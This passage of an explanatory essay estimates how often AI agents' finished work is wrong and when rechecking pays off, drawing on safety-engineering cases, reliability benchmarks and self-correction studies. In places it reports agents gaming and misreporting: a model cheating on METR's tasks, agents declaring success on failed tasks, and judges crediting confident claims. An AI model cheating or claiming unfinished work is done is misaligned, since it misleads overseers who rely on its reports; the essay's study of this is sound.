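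Backup protection can hide this drift. If a system has several defences, removing one has no visible effect while the others hold, so nobody learns how much it mattered. Each person's safe limit also depends on what others have already removed. In Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, the causes included overloaded lorries, excess passengers and time pressure. Different people were responsible for these, and none of them could easily see all the causes together.

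Rasmussen relied heavily on accident reports, which leave out organisations that took similar shortcuts for years without harm, so his examples can't show how often drift leads to harm. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift. The simulation shows that the pressures he described are enough to produce drift, but not how strong they are in real organisations.

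He also doubted that large margins would solve the problem. People adapt to them, and excessive margins tend to shrink unpredictably under pressure. Safety campaigns help only while they continue to counteract that pressure. He thought it more promising to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. For an AI agent, this could mean showing the break-even loss and the current estimates to anyone who proposes to remove a check.

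In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) describes how the same pressure affects individual decisions. ETTO stands for efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People have limited time and effort, so what they use for preparing and checking isn't available for doing the work. They save effort with rules of thumb such as "Normally OK, no need to check" and by assuming that someone else has checked or will check.

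These shortcuts are often sensible. Hollnagel's slides compare standard radio phrases in air traffic control with a shorter version that saves 1.7 seconds. At 700 transmissions an hour, saving one second on each frees more than 11 minutes. He argues that such a trade-off is never wrong in itself, and that people tend to demand thoroughness only after choosing efficiency has turned out badly.

But success is weak evidence that a shortcut is safe. Hollnagel retells a 1931 case of a saw operator who pushed boards past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He had done this more than 1,500 times without injury before he lost his thumb. If the risk were 1 in 1,500 per cut, more than a third of operators would get through 1,500 cuts unhurt. Similarly, one in 500 of the shipping agent's addresses is wrong. If the shop stopped its lookups for 100 orders, there would be an 82% chance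 that no parcel would go astray and the trial would look like a success.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. In an MD-83, a large screw turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps keep the plane level. The nut's threads had worn away, and when they failed, the pilots lost control. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the airline reduced two protections over the years.

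The first was grease, which slows the wear. In 1987 the airline greased the screw every 500 flight hours. It extended the interval to 1,000 hours in 1988, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. The second was measuring the thread wear, which the airline did every 5,000 hours in 1985, about every 6,400 by 1988 and about every 9,550 from 1996.

Each change made the other more dangerous. One missed greasing left 1,000 hours between greasings at the 1987 interval and about 5,100 at the 1996 interval, when mechanics also had fewer chances to notice the wear. They last measured the threads on this aircraft in September 1997, and the next check wasn't due until March 2000. If the airline had followed the manufacturer's interval for wear checks, mechanics would have done another at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash and might have found the problem.

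The changes had looked reasonable. The airline was still greasing the screw more often than the manual required, because the manufacturer had extended its recommended interval to 3,600 hours. The manufacturer had done so without consulting its design engineers. The airline supported the 1996 change to its major maintenance visits with records from five aircraft, but nobody assessed the wear check separately. The NTSB was concerned that the airline and the regulator had apparently treated the lack of significant maintenance history for the screw as enough reason to check it less often. Checking less often also produced fewer measurements that could have shown the airline and the regulator were wrong.

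Other airlines' experience could have given false comfort too. US Airways greased at about the same interval, and inspections after the crash found no reportable problems in its 62 aircraft of this type, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). They found six in Alaska's fleet of 34. The long interval didn't guarantee excessive wear, but it left less margin for a missed or badly done greasing. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* page adds that dried residue had blocked the passage that should have carried grease to the threads. After the crash, the FAA required greasing every 650 hours and a wear check every 2,000.

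An AI agent's checks can disappear in a similar way if a company cuts the whole checking budget because most checks find nothing, or if training rewards the agent for finishing sooner. To avoid this, the company should record what each check protects against, and remove a check only with evidence that the risk has fallen or that something else now covers it. NASA did something like this when it accepted a safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft instead of 1.5. Engineers added other safeguards, Zipay and colleagues report, such as updating the flight software on launch day to control loads during ascent.

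### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers can test samples of steel until they fail and use the results for later batches of the same grade. But a new version of a model may make different errors from the old one, even on the same tasks, so a company can't spend seven years calibrating its checks. It has to remeasure the error, fix and break rates for each version, and use a wider margin until it has the results.

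A model's errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 quotes a day and 2% are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 200 quotes are wrong each day, and a modest sample will show the problem. But the average would also be 2% if the agent misread the price list on one day in 50 and got every quote wrong that day. The samples would contain no errors for weeks, and the company might decide it could stop checking.

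The simple reliability index assumes that strength and load vary independently, but a hard task can make a model more likely to err and its checks less likely to detect the error. In the beam example, the equivalent would be weaker steel on days with heavier loads. With a correlation of −0.5 between strength and load, the chance of failure rises from 2.3% to 5%, although the averages and standard deviations stay the same.

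Extra checking by the same model is a less reliable safety margin than extra steel in a beam, because the model can repeat its mistakes or change a right answer to a wrong one. A company that wants more protection may therefore need a different kind of check.

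## Estimating how likely it is that finished work is wrong

The rule for checking depends heavily on p, the chance that the work is wrong. An agent can estimate p by starting with its error rate on similar work, called the base rate, and adjusting it for what it knows about the particular case.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent has processed 1,000 invoices and got 100 of them wrong. When it rereads its work, 30% of the wrong invoices look right to it, and so do 95% of the right ones. So 885 invoices look right, made up of 855 that are right and 30 that are wrong, which is an error rate of 3.4%. Of the 115 that look wrong, 70 are wrong, or 61%.

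This is an example of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

**new odds = old odds × (share of wrong results with the sign / share of right results with the sign)**

The initial odds of an error are 100 to 900, or 0.111. Because the invoice looks right, we multiply those odds by 0.30/0.95, or 0.316, to get new odds of 0.035. Dividing 0.035 by 1.035 gives a 3.4% probability of an error.

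The base rate of errors matters as much as whether the work looks right. If half of the invoices were wrong, 24% of those that look right would be wrong. If only 1% were wrong, the figure would be 0.3%.

To measure error rates, someone has to check a random sample thoroughly, including results that look fine. Complaints aren't enough, because customers don't notice every error. Even if a sample of 300 results contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%.

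### How small errors add up

An agent that is very reliable at each step can still be unreliable over a long task. If each step is 99% reliable and a task needs all 100 of its steps to be right, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is 90%.

This calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, the rate of unrepaired mistakes would fall from 1% to 0.5% per step, and its chance of finishing correctly would rise from 37% to 61%.

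It also assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half. The average is still 1% per step, but the agent now finishes 57% of its 100-step tasks correctly. A company that knows which half a task belongs to can estimate p much more accurately than one that uses the average, because p is zero for one half and 87% for the other.

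### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, mostly on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length means the time a human expert needs, which is usually several times longer than the agent takes.

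Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a very simple model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be about a seventieth, which is less than a minute.

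Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. The rate declined for every model, and more steeply for humans. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

For a given 50% horizon, a declining failure rate means that agents are less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes with a constant failure rate, but about 37 seconds with the typical decline that Ord describes. We can't determine the true figure from the data. Ord points out that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most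 of them very short.

Later models also depart from the half-life pattern. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data file for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. Their 50% horizons are about 4 to 10 times as long as their 80% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them only about three times as long. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes.

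### Why the failure rate may only seem to fall

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that data of this kind can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because long tasks and short tasks are different tasks. Suppose an agent gets through each ten minutes of work 90% of the time on easy tasks and 40% of the time on hard ones, and half of the tasks are easy. It completes 65% of ten-minute tasks and 48.5% of twenty-minute tasks. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a success rate of about 75% for the second ten minutes, which makes them look safer than the first, even though the agent's success rate never changes on either kind of task.

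METR's results suggest that tasks differ this much. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so about 50% would be a poor estimate of p for most of these tasks.

Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard in a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same chain continued to 48 steps, it got the first 24 right in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the request. When the chains given to a second model, gpt-oss-20b, grew from 48 steps to 96, its success rate on the first 48 fell by 31.5 percentage points.

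These were small models doing one kind of arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the effect is a reason not to estimate error rates on long tasks by compounding the per-step rate from short ones. Splitting long tasks might help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to roughly the level for short tasks.

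The horizons themselves are uncertain as well:

- Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that plausible errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.
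- METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. According to Metavert, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.
- METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

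A company with no records of its own can therefore use a time horizon to make a first guess, but that guess can't replace a count of how often the agent gets a particular kind of task wrong.

### Error rates on paid and business work

Benchmarks closer to ordinary work still show high failure rates, though they define failure differently. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 met this standard on 41.3% of projects, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The remaining 58.7% of Fable's projects weren't necessarily wrong, since a client might accept a design slightly worse than a professional's. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, so a single release can make a base rate outdated.

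A success rate from one run of each task doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. Researchers use a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which is a much easier standard to meet.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row was 18%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of single runs and had a 47% chance of 20 successes in a row. If its failures had been spread evenly across the tasks, that chance would have been about 1 in 50,000, so it must have succeeded almost every time on about half the tasks and usually failed on the rest.

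For a model like this, p depends mostly on the kind of task. A company can run a few typical tasks repeatedly and sort them into those the agent handles reliably and those it doesn't. Tasks would be harder to sort for the older GPT-5.2, which succeeded in 46% of single runs but had only a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. More of its failures were due to chance.

An average can also hide a type of task that agents nearly always fail. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analyses with several stages, gives a task full marks only if the agent makes every decision correctly on all three attempts. GLM-5.3-Flash earned full marks on 31% of the tasks in one category and on none of the 18 in another. Eleven of the 13 agents scored zero in the second category.

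*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months, running each task five times. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, and agents that could do a task often failed to do it consistently. In a simulated customer service job, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke rules much less often.

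Some apparent failures are errors in the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service test because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Grading can also count failures as successes. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. A clinic or law firm should find out what counted as failure and whether a person reviewed the grades before it uses any published rate as its own p.

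### When an agent reports success

An agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence that the work is right. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' final messages with what had changed in the apps and databases they were using. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, agents that explicitly signal completion did so in 75.8% of the cases where they had failed.

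Suppose an agent with a 10% error rate always reports success when its work is right, and does so 75.8% of the time when its work is wrong. A report of success then lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to about 7.8%. The rate of false success reports varied between models from 13% to 89% within each benchmark, so a report from one agent can be much stronger evidence than one from another.

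These false reports often follow real work. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a coding agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change the user wanted never arrived. The passing tests were evidence that the code worked, but they couldn't show whether the agent had delivered it.

False reports may be most common on tasks that seem safe. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found higher rates on easier tasks, where agents claimed to be finished after barely exploring. Smyth and colleagues suggest that harder or more tedious work can also encourage false reports, because doing it takes more effort while claiming to have done it still takes little. So a company should measure the rate separately for easy and hard tasks.

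An AI should also be careful about using a second model to measure how often finished work is wrong. AI judges often took a confident closing message as evidence of success, and some gave agents credit for long, complicated sequences of actions. An error rate measured by such a judge will be too low.

### Stated confidence

An agent can also rate its own confidence. Its ratings are well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. They discriminate well if right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones. An agent may be good at one and bad at the other. For example, an agent that is right 90% of the time and always says "90%" is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check.

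Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, improved in the customer service test. It did not improve on GAIA, a set of general research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Correcting the ratings with past results can fix poor calibration, but it does little for discrimination, because every answer rated 90% moves to the same new number.

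Even when an agent's confidence ratings are accurate, it will be confident in some wrong answers. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. It says it is 95% sure of 700 of them, and 35 of those are wrong. The 95% figure is exactly right, but a company that checked only the other 300 answers would miss 35% of the errors. Someone deciding whether to rely on confidence should count how many past errors the agent was sure about.

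### Agreement between repeated attempts

Another signal is whether the agent reaches the same result when it redoes the task from the beginning. If two attempts disagree, at least one is wrong. If they agree, both may be right, or the agent may have made the same mistake twice.

Suppose 10% of an agent's answers are wrong, and a second attempt agrees with 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Agreement lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 4.7%, and disagreement raises it to 40%. If the second attempt agreed with 80% of the wrong answers, agreement would lower the chance to only 9%.

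Repeated attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. The failed attempts may have given different wrong answers, so comparing them could still have exposed some of the errors. But comparing answers is likely to help least with confident errors, such as a misread request, because the agent will probably misread the request the same way next time.

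Rewording the request between attempts may help. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models gave worse results when a request was reworded, so a result that stays the same after rewording is a little more convincing. Repeating also works only for steps that do no harm when repeated, such as drafting a payment but not sending it.

### Probes of internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain information about whether an answer is right, even if the model doesn't express or use that information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for such information in six small open reasoning models. They split each reasoning trace into chunks at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and had another model mark the answer in each chunk as right or wrong. They then trained a probe, a very small neural network, to predict the mark from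 the reasoning model's internal state at the end of the chunk.

Discrimination is how often a probe gives a right answer a higher score than a wrong one. It would be 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect signal. With one 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's discrimination was 0.84 on a standard set of maths problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. With a larger model, it was over 0.9 on hard competition problems. The probes' confidence was usually within about 10 percentage points of their accuracy.

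On the standard maths problems, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model judged answers correctly up to 79% of the time. But about 77% of that model's answers were right, so a probe that called every answer right would have been almost as accurate.

The probes also did worse on unfamiliar problems. A probe trained on school maths scored 0.56 on logic puzzles, little better than chance. One trained on the standard maths problems still distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well on the competition problems, scoring 0.76, but its confidence was off by 28 percentage points. A company would need to retest its probe whenever the work changed, and could use one only with access to the model's internals.

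Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model's reasoning once an answer scored at least 0.9. This cut token use by 19% and left accuracy unchanged at 88.6%, so the probe can identify many answers that need no more thought. The test doesn't show whether the probe catches confident errors, because stopping early on a highly scored wrong answer wouldn't change accuracy if the model would have kept that answer anyway.

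### Cheap signs of trouble

The harness can detect some signs of error with almost no extra computation, such as output that is cut off or has no usable answer. On Zhao's longest chains, gpt-oss-20b gave no readable answer in 69 of 800 runs, including 21 that ran out of tokens. Any check for a readable answer would have caught all 69.

An agent's report can also conflict with the log of its actions. Some of the false successes in AppWorld came from agents that read the data and never changed anything. If a user asks an agent to update an address and the log contains no update, p is close to 100%, however confident the agent sounds. The harness can also count how many files an agent opened before claiming to have reviewed them all, or check whether the agent looked anything up before answering.

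A tool error followed by a successful retry may be only weak evidence that the final result is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with tool faults and with changes such as renamed data fields. A tool that the agent has never used is more of a concern, because the company has no base rate for it and should allow a wider margin.

Ambiguous requests deserve particular attention because they can make the other signals misleading. If "the Springfield office" could mean two places, the agent may pick the wrong one and do everything else correctly. Its confidence may still be high, and its repeated attempts may agree. The harness could check the request against the customer's records and flag any name that matches more than one entry.

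### A worked estimate

The following example, with invented numbers, combines a base rate with three signs. An agent prepares payments to suppliers. The company has audited 2,000 payments that the agent prepared using the current version of the model and found 80 wrong, or 4%. The odds of an error are therefore 80 to 1,920, or 0.042.

The agent has now prepared a payment and is at least 95% confident in it. A second attempt gave the same result. But the supplier has two bank accounts on file, and the invoice doesn't make clear which one to use. The audit shows how common each sign was:

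| Sign | Among wrong payments | Among right payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at least 95% confident | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Second attempt agrees | 60% | 95% | 0.63 |
| Two possible accounts | 20% | 4% | 5 |

Multiplying the old odds by all three ratios gives 0.082, or a 7.6% chance of an error. The ambiguity outweighs the two reassuring signs.

This figure is too low, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent. An agent that is confident in a mistake is more likely to repeat it. Suppose that, among the payments in the audit that the agent was confident about, the second attempt agreed with 90% of the wrong ones and 98% of the right ones. The ratio for agreement is then 0.92 instead of 0.63, and the chance of an error is 10.7%.

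The difference can change the decision. Suppose a wrong payment costs the company $250. Phoning the supplier costs $20 of an employee's time, fixes 90% of wrong payments and never makes a correct payment wrong. The call would save about $17 on average if the chance of an error is 7.6% and about $24 if it is 10.7%, so the agent should call only at the higher figure. Without the ambiguity, the chance of an error would be 2.3% and the call would save only about $5.

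The estimate still needs a margin of error. If the second account made errors five times as likely even among payments with both reassuring signs, only about 67 of the 2,000 audited payments would have had all three signs, and about 7 of those would have been wrong. With so few cases, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 20%, and the call is worth making only if that rate is above about 9%.

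## How often a second look fixes errors and how often it breaks correct work

Whether an agent should check its work again depends on how often it is wrong, how many wrong results a second look fixes, and how many correct ones it breaks. Researchers have measured the last two for dozens of models, and the results range from large gains to large losses.

### Counting fixes and breaks

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It looks at every answer again, repairs 30 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 18 of the 900 right ones. It now has 912 right answers. The fix rate is 30%, the break rate is 2%, and accuracy has risen by 1.2 percentage points. In general:

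**change in the share of right results = p·f − (1 − p)·b**

This is the bracketed term from the rule for when to check. Reitich points out that it is exact accounting, not a model of how checks behave. If someone grades the same results before and after a check, the fixes and breaks account for the whole change. The calculation becomes uncertain only when a company uses past rates to predict the effect on new work.

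After the second look, 18 people who would have received a right answer get a wrong one. A reader who saw only that accuracy rose from 90% to 91.2% could mistake this for a small and harmless improvement.

As the price quotes showed, work that is already good is hard for a check to improve. The table gives the break-even points:

| Share right before the check | Fix rate must exceed the break rate by a factor of | Highest tolerable break rate if the check fixes half of all errors |
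|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 75% | 3 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

When 99% of results are already right, even a check that fixes every error introduces more errors than it removes if it breaks slightly more than 1% of the right results. Confirming that the break rate is below 1% takes a large sample of right results.

Liu and Meng independently reached the same boundary in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. They model repeated revision as answers moving between right and wrong. If each round fixed a constant fraction f of wrong answers and broke a constant fraction b of right ones, accuracy would settle at f/(f + b), whatever it was at the start. With a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 2%, that level is about 94%. An agent that starts at 90% accuracy moves up towards it, while one that starts at 97% drops to 96% after one round.

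The rates of fixing errors and breaking correct work may change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that, over successive rounds of correction, models became less and less able to recognise the right answers still under review.

### What an early result hid

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to 200 school maths problems without outside help. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. The result became some of the best-known evidence that models can't correct themselves.

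Reitich worked out from the two totals that GPT-4 must have spoiled eight more answers than it repaired. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so it repaired between 0 and 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17. The break rate was therefore between about 4% and 9%, but the fix rate could have been anything from zero to 100%.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 revised only the wrong answers, and it then got 195 right. Since it couldn't spoil any correct answers, it must have fixed exactly four of the nine errors. GPT-4 could fix some mistakes once someone else had identified them.

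Other early work agreed that finding the mistake was the hard part. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) told models where their reasoning went wrong, and the gains on wrong answers outweighed the losses on right ones. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier study in which a model corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those with answers that split into parts.

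### The rates belong to the check as well as the model

In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, Llama 3.2 did worse after reading worked solutions from Mistral, another small model. On one set of 500 problems, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right answers wrong the second time. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and got only 10 of its 173 right answers wrong, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

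What the model reads during the check can matter just as much. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that had passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and it broke 100 when it also received supporting material written by another model. A company therefore can't apply a model's fix and break rates from one check to a different one. It has to measure them with the same instructions, inputs and kind of work that it plans to use.

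### Rechecks during reasoning

Models also check their work while they are still reasoning. Long and colleagues collected traces from four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of maths problems. GPT-5 labelled whether each step reflected on the model's own reasoning, whether each reflection changed strategy or rechecked an earlier result, and whether each recheck found a mistake.

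Reflection often took up a third or more of the steps. In the traces of one model, Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks. Across the sets of problems, about 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. All four models reflected most on MATH-500, although its problems are easier than those from the AIME, a US competition that supplied two of the other sets. So the models weren't concentrating their checks where errors were most likely.

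In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning that models do after reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems. A language model found each point in a trace where an answer appeared, and a separate program marked the answer right or wrong. Human reviewers checked 426 of these points and agreed with 94% of them.

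More than 90% of the reflections did not change the answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Here too, models reflected more on easier problems.

Kang and colleagues found a lower share of corrective checks than Long and colleagues did, partly because the two teams counted different things. Long and colleagues counted rechecks of any intermediate result, such as a sum halfway through a solution. Many of those corrections would happen before the first answer appears, so Kang and colleagues would have credited them to the first answer. Kang and colleagues' confirmatory group also includes cases where the model repeated a wrong answer, so the 90% is not the share of answers that needed no correction.

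Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, also measured unneeded reasoning by cutting short traces that ended in a right answer and making the model answer immediately. Between 61% and 93% of the steps came after the point where the model could first answer correctly. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, the range was 46% to 85%.

Some of these problems were easy for the models. For two of the four models, the first step was enough in more than half of the correct traces. When a different model had to answer from the shortened traces, the unneeded share fell to between 31% and 60%. The study included only traces that ended in a correct answer, so it can't show how often more checking would have helped.

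### Why mostly confirmatory doesn't mean mostly useless

The share of checks that confirm the work depends mainly on how often the work is right, so it is a poor measure of how good a check is. If 95% of the work is right, a perfect check would confirm it 95% of the time, while a worthless check that approved everything would confirm it 100% of the time. These figures therefore don't show that models could drop most of their rechecks, and a company that removed checks because of a high confirmation rate could easily remove a perfect one.

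A recheck that finds a mistake 5% to 15% of the time is very productive by ordinary standards. The shipping agent's address lookup found a mistake in only one case in 500 and was still well worth its cost. If a recheck takes 200 tokens at $40 per million, it costs 0.8 cents, so at a 5% correction rate each correction costs 16 cents.

The gains that Kang and colleagues measured cost more, but they can also be worthwhile. If a model uses 5,000 tokens, at a cost of 20 cents, to reflect after its first answer, and this raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, each extra right answer costs $10. That is too much for a homework problem but well worth paying to avoid an error in a $3,000 price quote.

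Maths benchmarks don't measure how serious an error is, because every wrong answer loses one mark. They are also too small to reveal rare errors. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so removing a check that prevents a mistake in one case in 500 would lower the score by about one mark, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

Even when a recheck corrects a mistake, it doesn't necessarily rescue the final answer, because the model might have noticed the mistake later anyway. The best evidence that many rechecks are unnecessary comes from removing them. Long and colleagues built a system that stored past rechecks and whether each had found a mistake. Whenever the model began a new recheck, the system looked up similar ones and, if those had rarely found anything, inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% and kept accuracy about the same.

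That supports removing checks where the chance of error is known to be low, as the rule recommends, but not everywhere. Kang and colleagues tried a broader approach that stopped the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared or cut off later reflections. It saved 24.5% of tokens, but accuracy fell by up to 2.9%. A student might accept that loss, but a company that prepares payments probably wouldn't.

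Confirmatory rechecks may also be useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces in which the answer appeared either once or six times. The models trained on six appearances were about 4 percentage points more accurate. Almost all of this gain came from better first answers, so the extra rechecks had apparently taught the models to solve problems rather than to correct themselves.

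### Second looks at finished answers

In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) counted how often a second look fixed wrong answers and how often it broke correct ones, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. After each answer, they asked the model to run at least two checks designed for that answer, such as substituting it back into the equation or testing its units, and to change the answer only if a check failed.

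The fix and break rates below follow from the accuracies they report and the share of answers that the second look spoiled.

| Test | Right before | Fix rate | Break rate | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 59.0% | 45.6% | 3.7% | 75.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.4% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 93.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 76.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 72.3% |

When the model rechecked its answers to school maths problems, it fixed almost a fifth of the wrong ones and broke about one in 75 of the right ones. Accuracy did not improve, because right answers outnumbered wrong ones 14 to 1. On questions of everyday knowledge, where the model had little to check its answers against, it broke more than three right answers for every wrong one it fixed.

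Dip and colleagues then trained a gate to predict which answers a second look would fix, and checked only those, a method called selective verification. On MATH-500, the gate sent 48% of answers for a second look. This kept nearly all of the fixes, more than halved the number of correct answers broken, and brought accuracy to 76.3%. On school maths, the gate sent only 3% of answers, no correct answers were broken, and accuracy rose to 94.5%. A simple gate that used signs such as whether the answer had been cut off did almost as well as one built on a language model.

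But allowing a longer first attempt worked just as well as selective verification, with fewer tokens. When Dip and colleagues doubled the first attempt's 4,096-token limit and skipped the second look, the model scored 76.0% on MATH-500 and used 28% fewer tokens than with selective verification. On school maths it scored 94.5%, again with fewer tokens.

Many of the first attempts had failed because the model reached its length limit. On school maths, the limit cut off only 38 of 1,319 attempts, and a second look raised accuracy on those from 15.8% to 52.6%. Among the attempts the model had finished, always looking again lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. Most of the benefit came from finishing incomplete work, so anyone who sees a large gain from self-checks should first try raising that limit.

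### When repaired formatting passes for self-correction

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions. It gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and runs out of tokens on the other 10 before it states an answer. The marking program counts those 10 as wrong. On a second pass, the model states an answer to all 10, and 8 are right. Accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but the model hasn't found any mistakes in its reasoning.

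Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, tested how much apparent self-correction is of this kind. They split each change in accuracy into the part from questions where the marking program could read an answer both before and after the revision, and the part from questions where it could read only one of the two. They did this for 29 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 12 billion parameters.

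In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, formatting generally accounted for more of the change than revised answers did. Self-correction seemed to do harm with the first prompts, which showed a placeholder where the answer should go. Models sometimes copied the placeholder, and some models, when asked to revise, worked through the whole problem again and ran out of tokens. With clearer prompts and more tokens, self-correction seemed to help, because most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers. The effect on readable answers stayed small in both cases.

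To test the explanation more directly, Chen and colleagues kept the models' existing reasoning and forced them to end it with a readable answer. In a typical combination, this removed 71% of the gap between the total change and the change in readable answers. In the two combinations with the largest effects, much of the gap remained. Forcing an answer also gives the model another chance to decide, so the test can't prove that the model had already reached that answer.

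The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed their readable answers, often for the worse. Two much larger models showed no net change in readable answers on any task tested, even where total accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 percentage points. That part of the evidence is weaker because so many first answers were unreadable.

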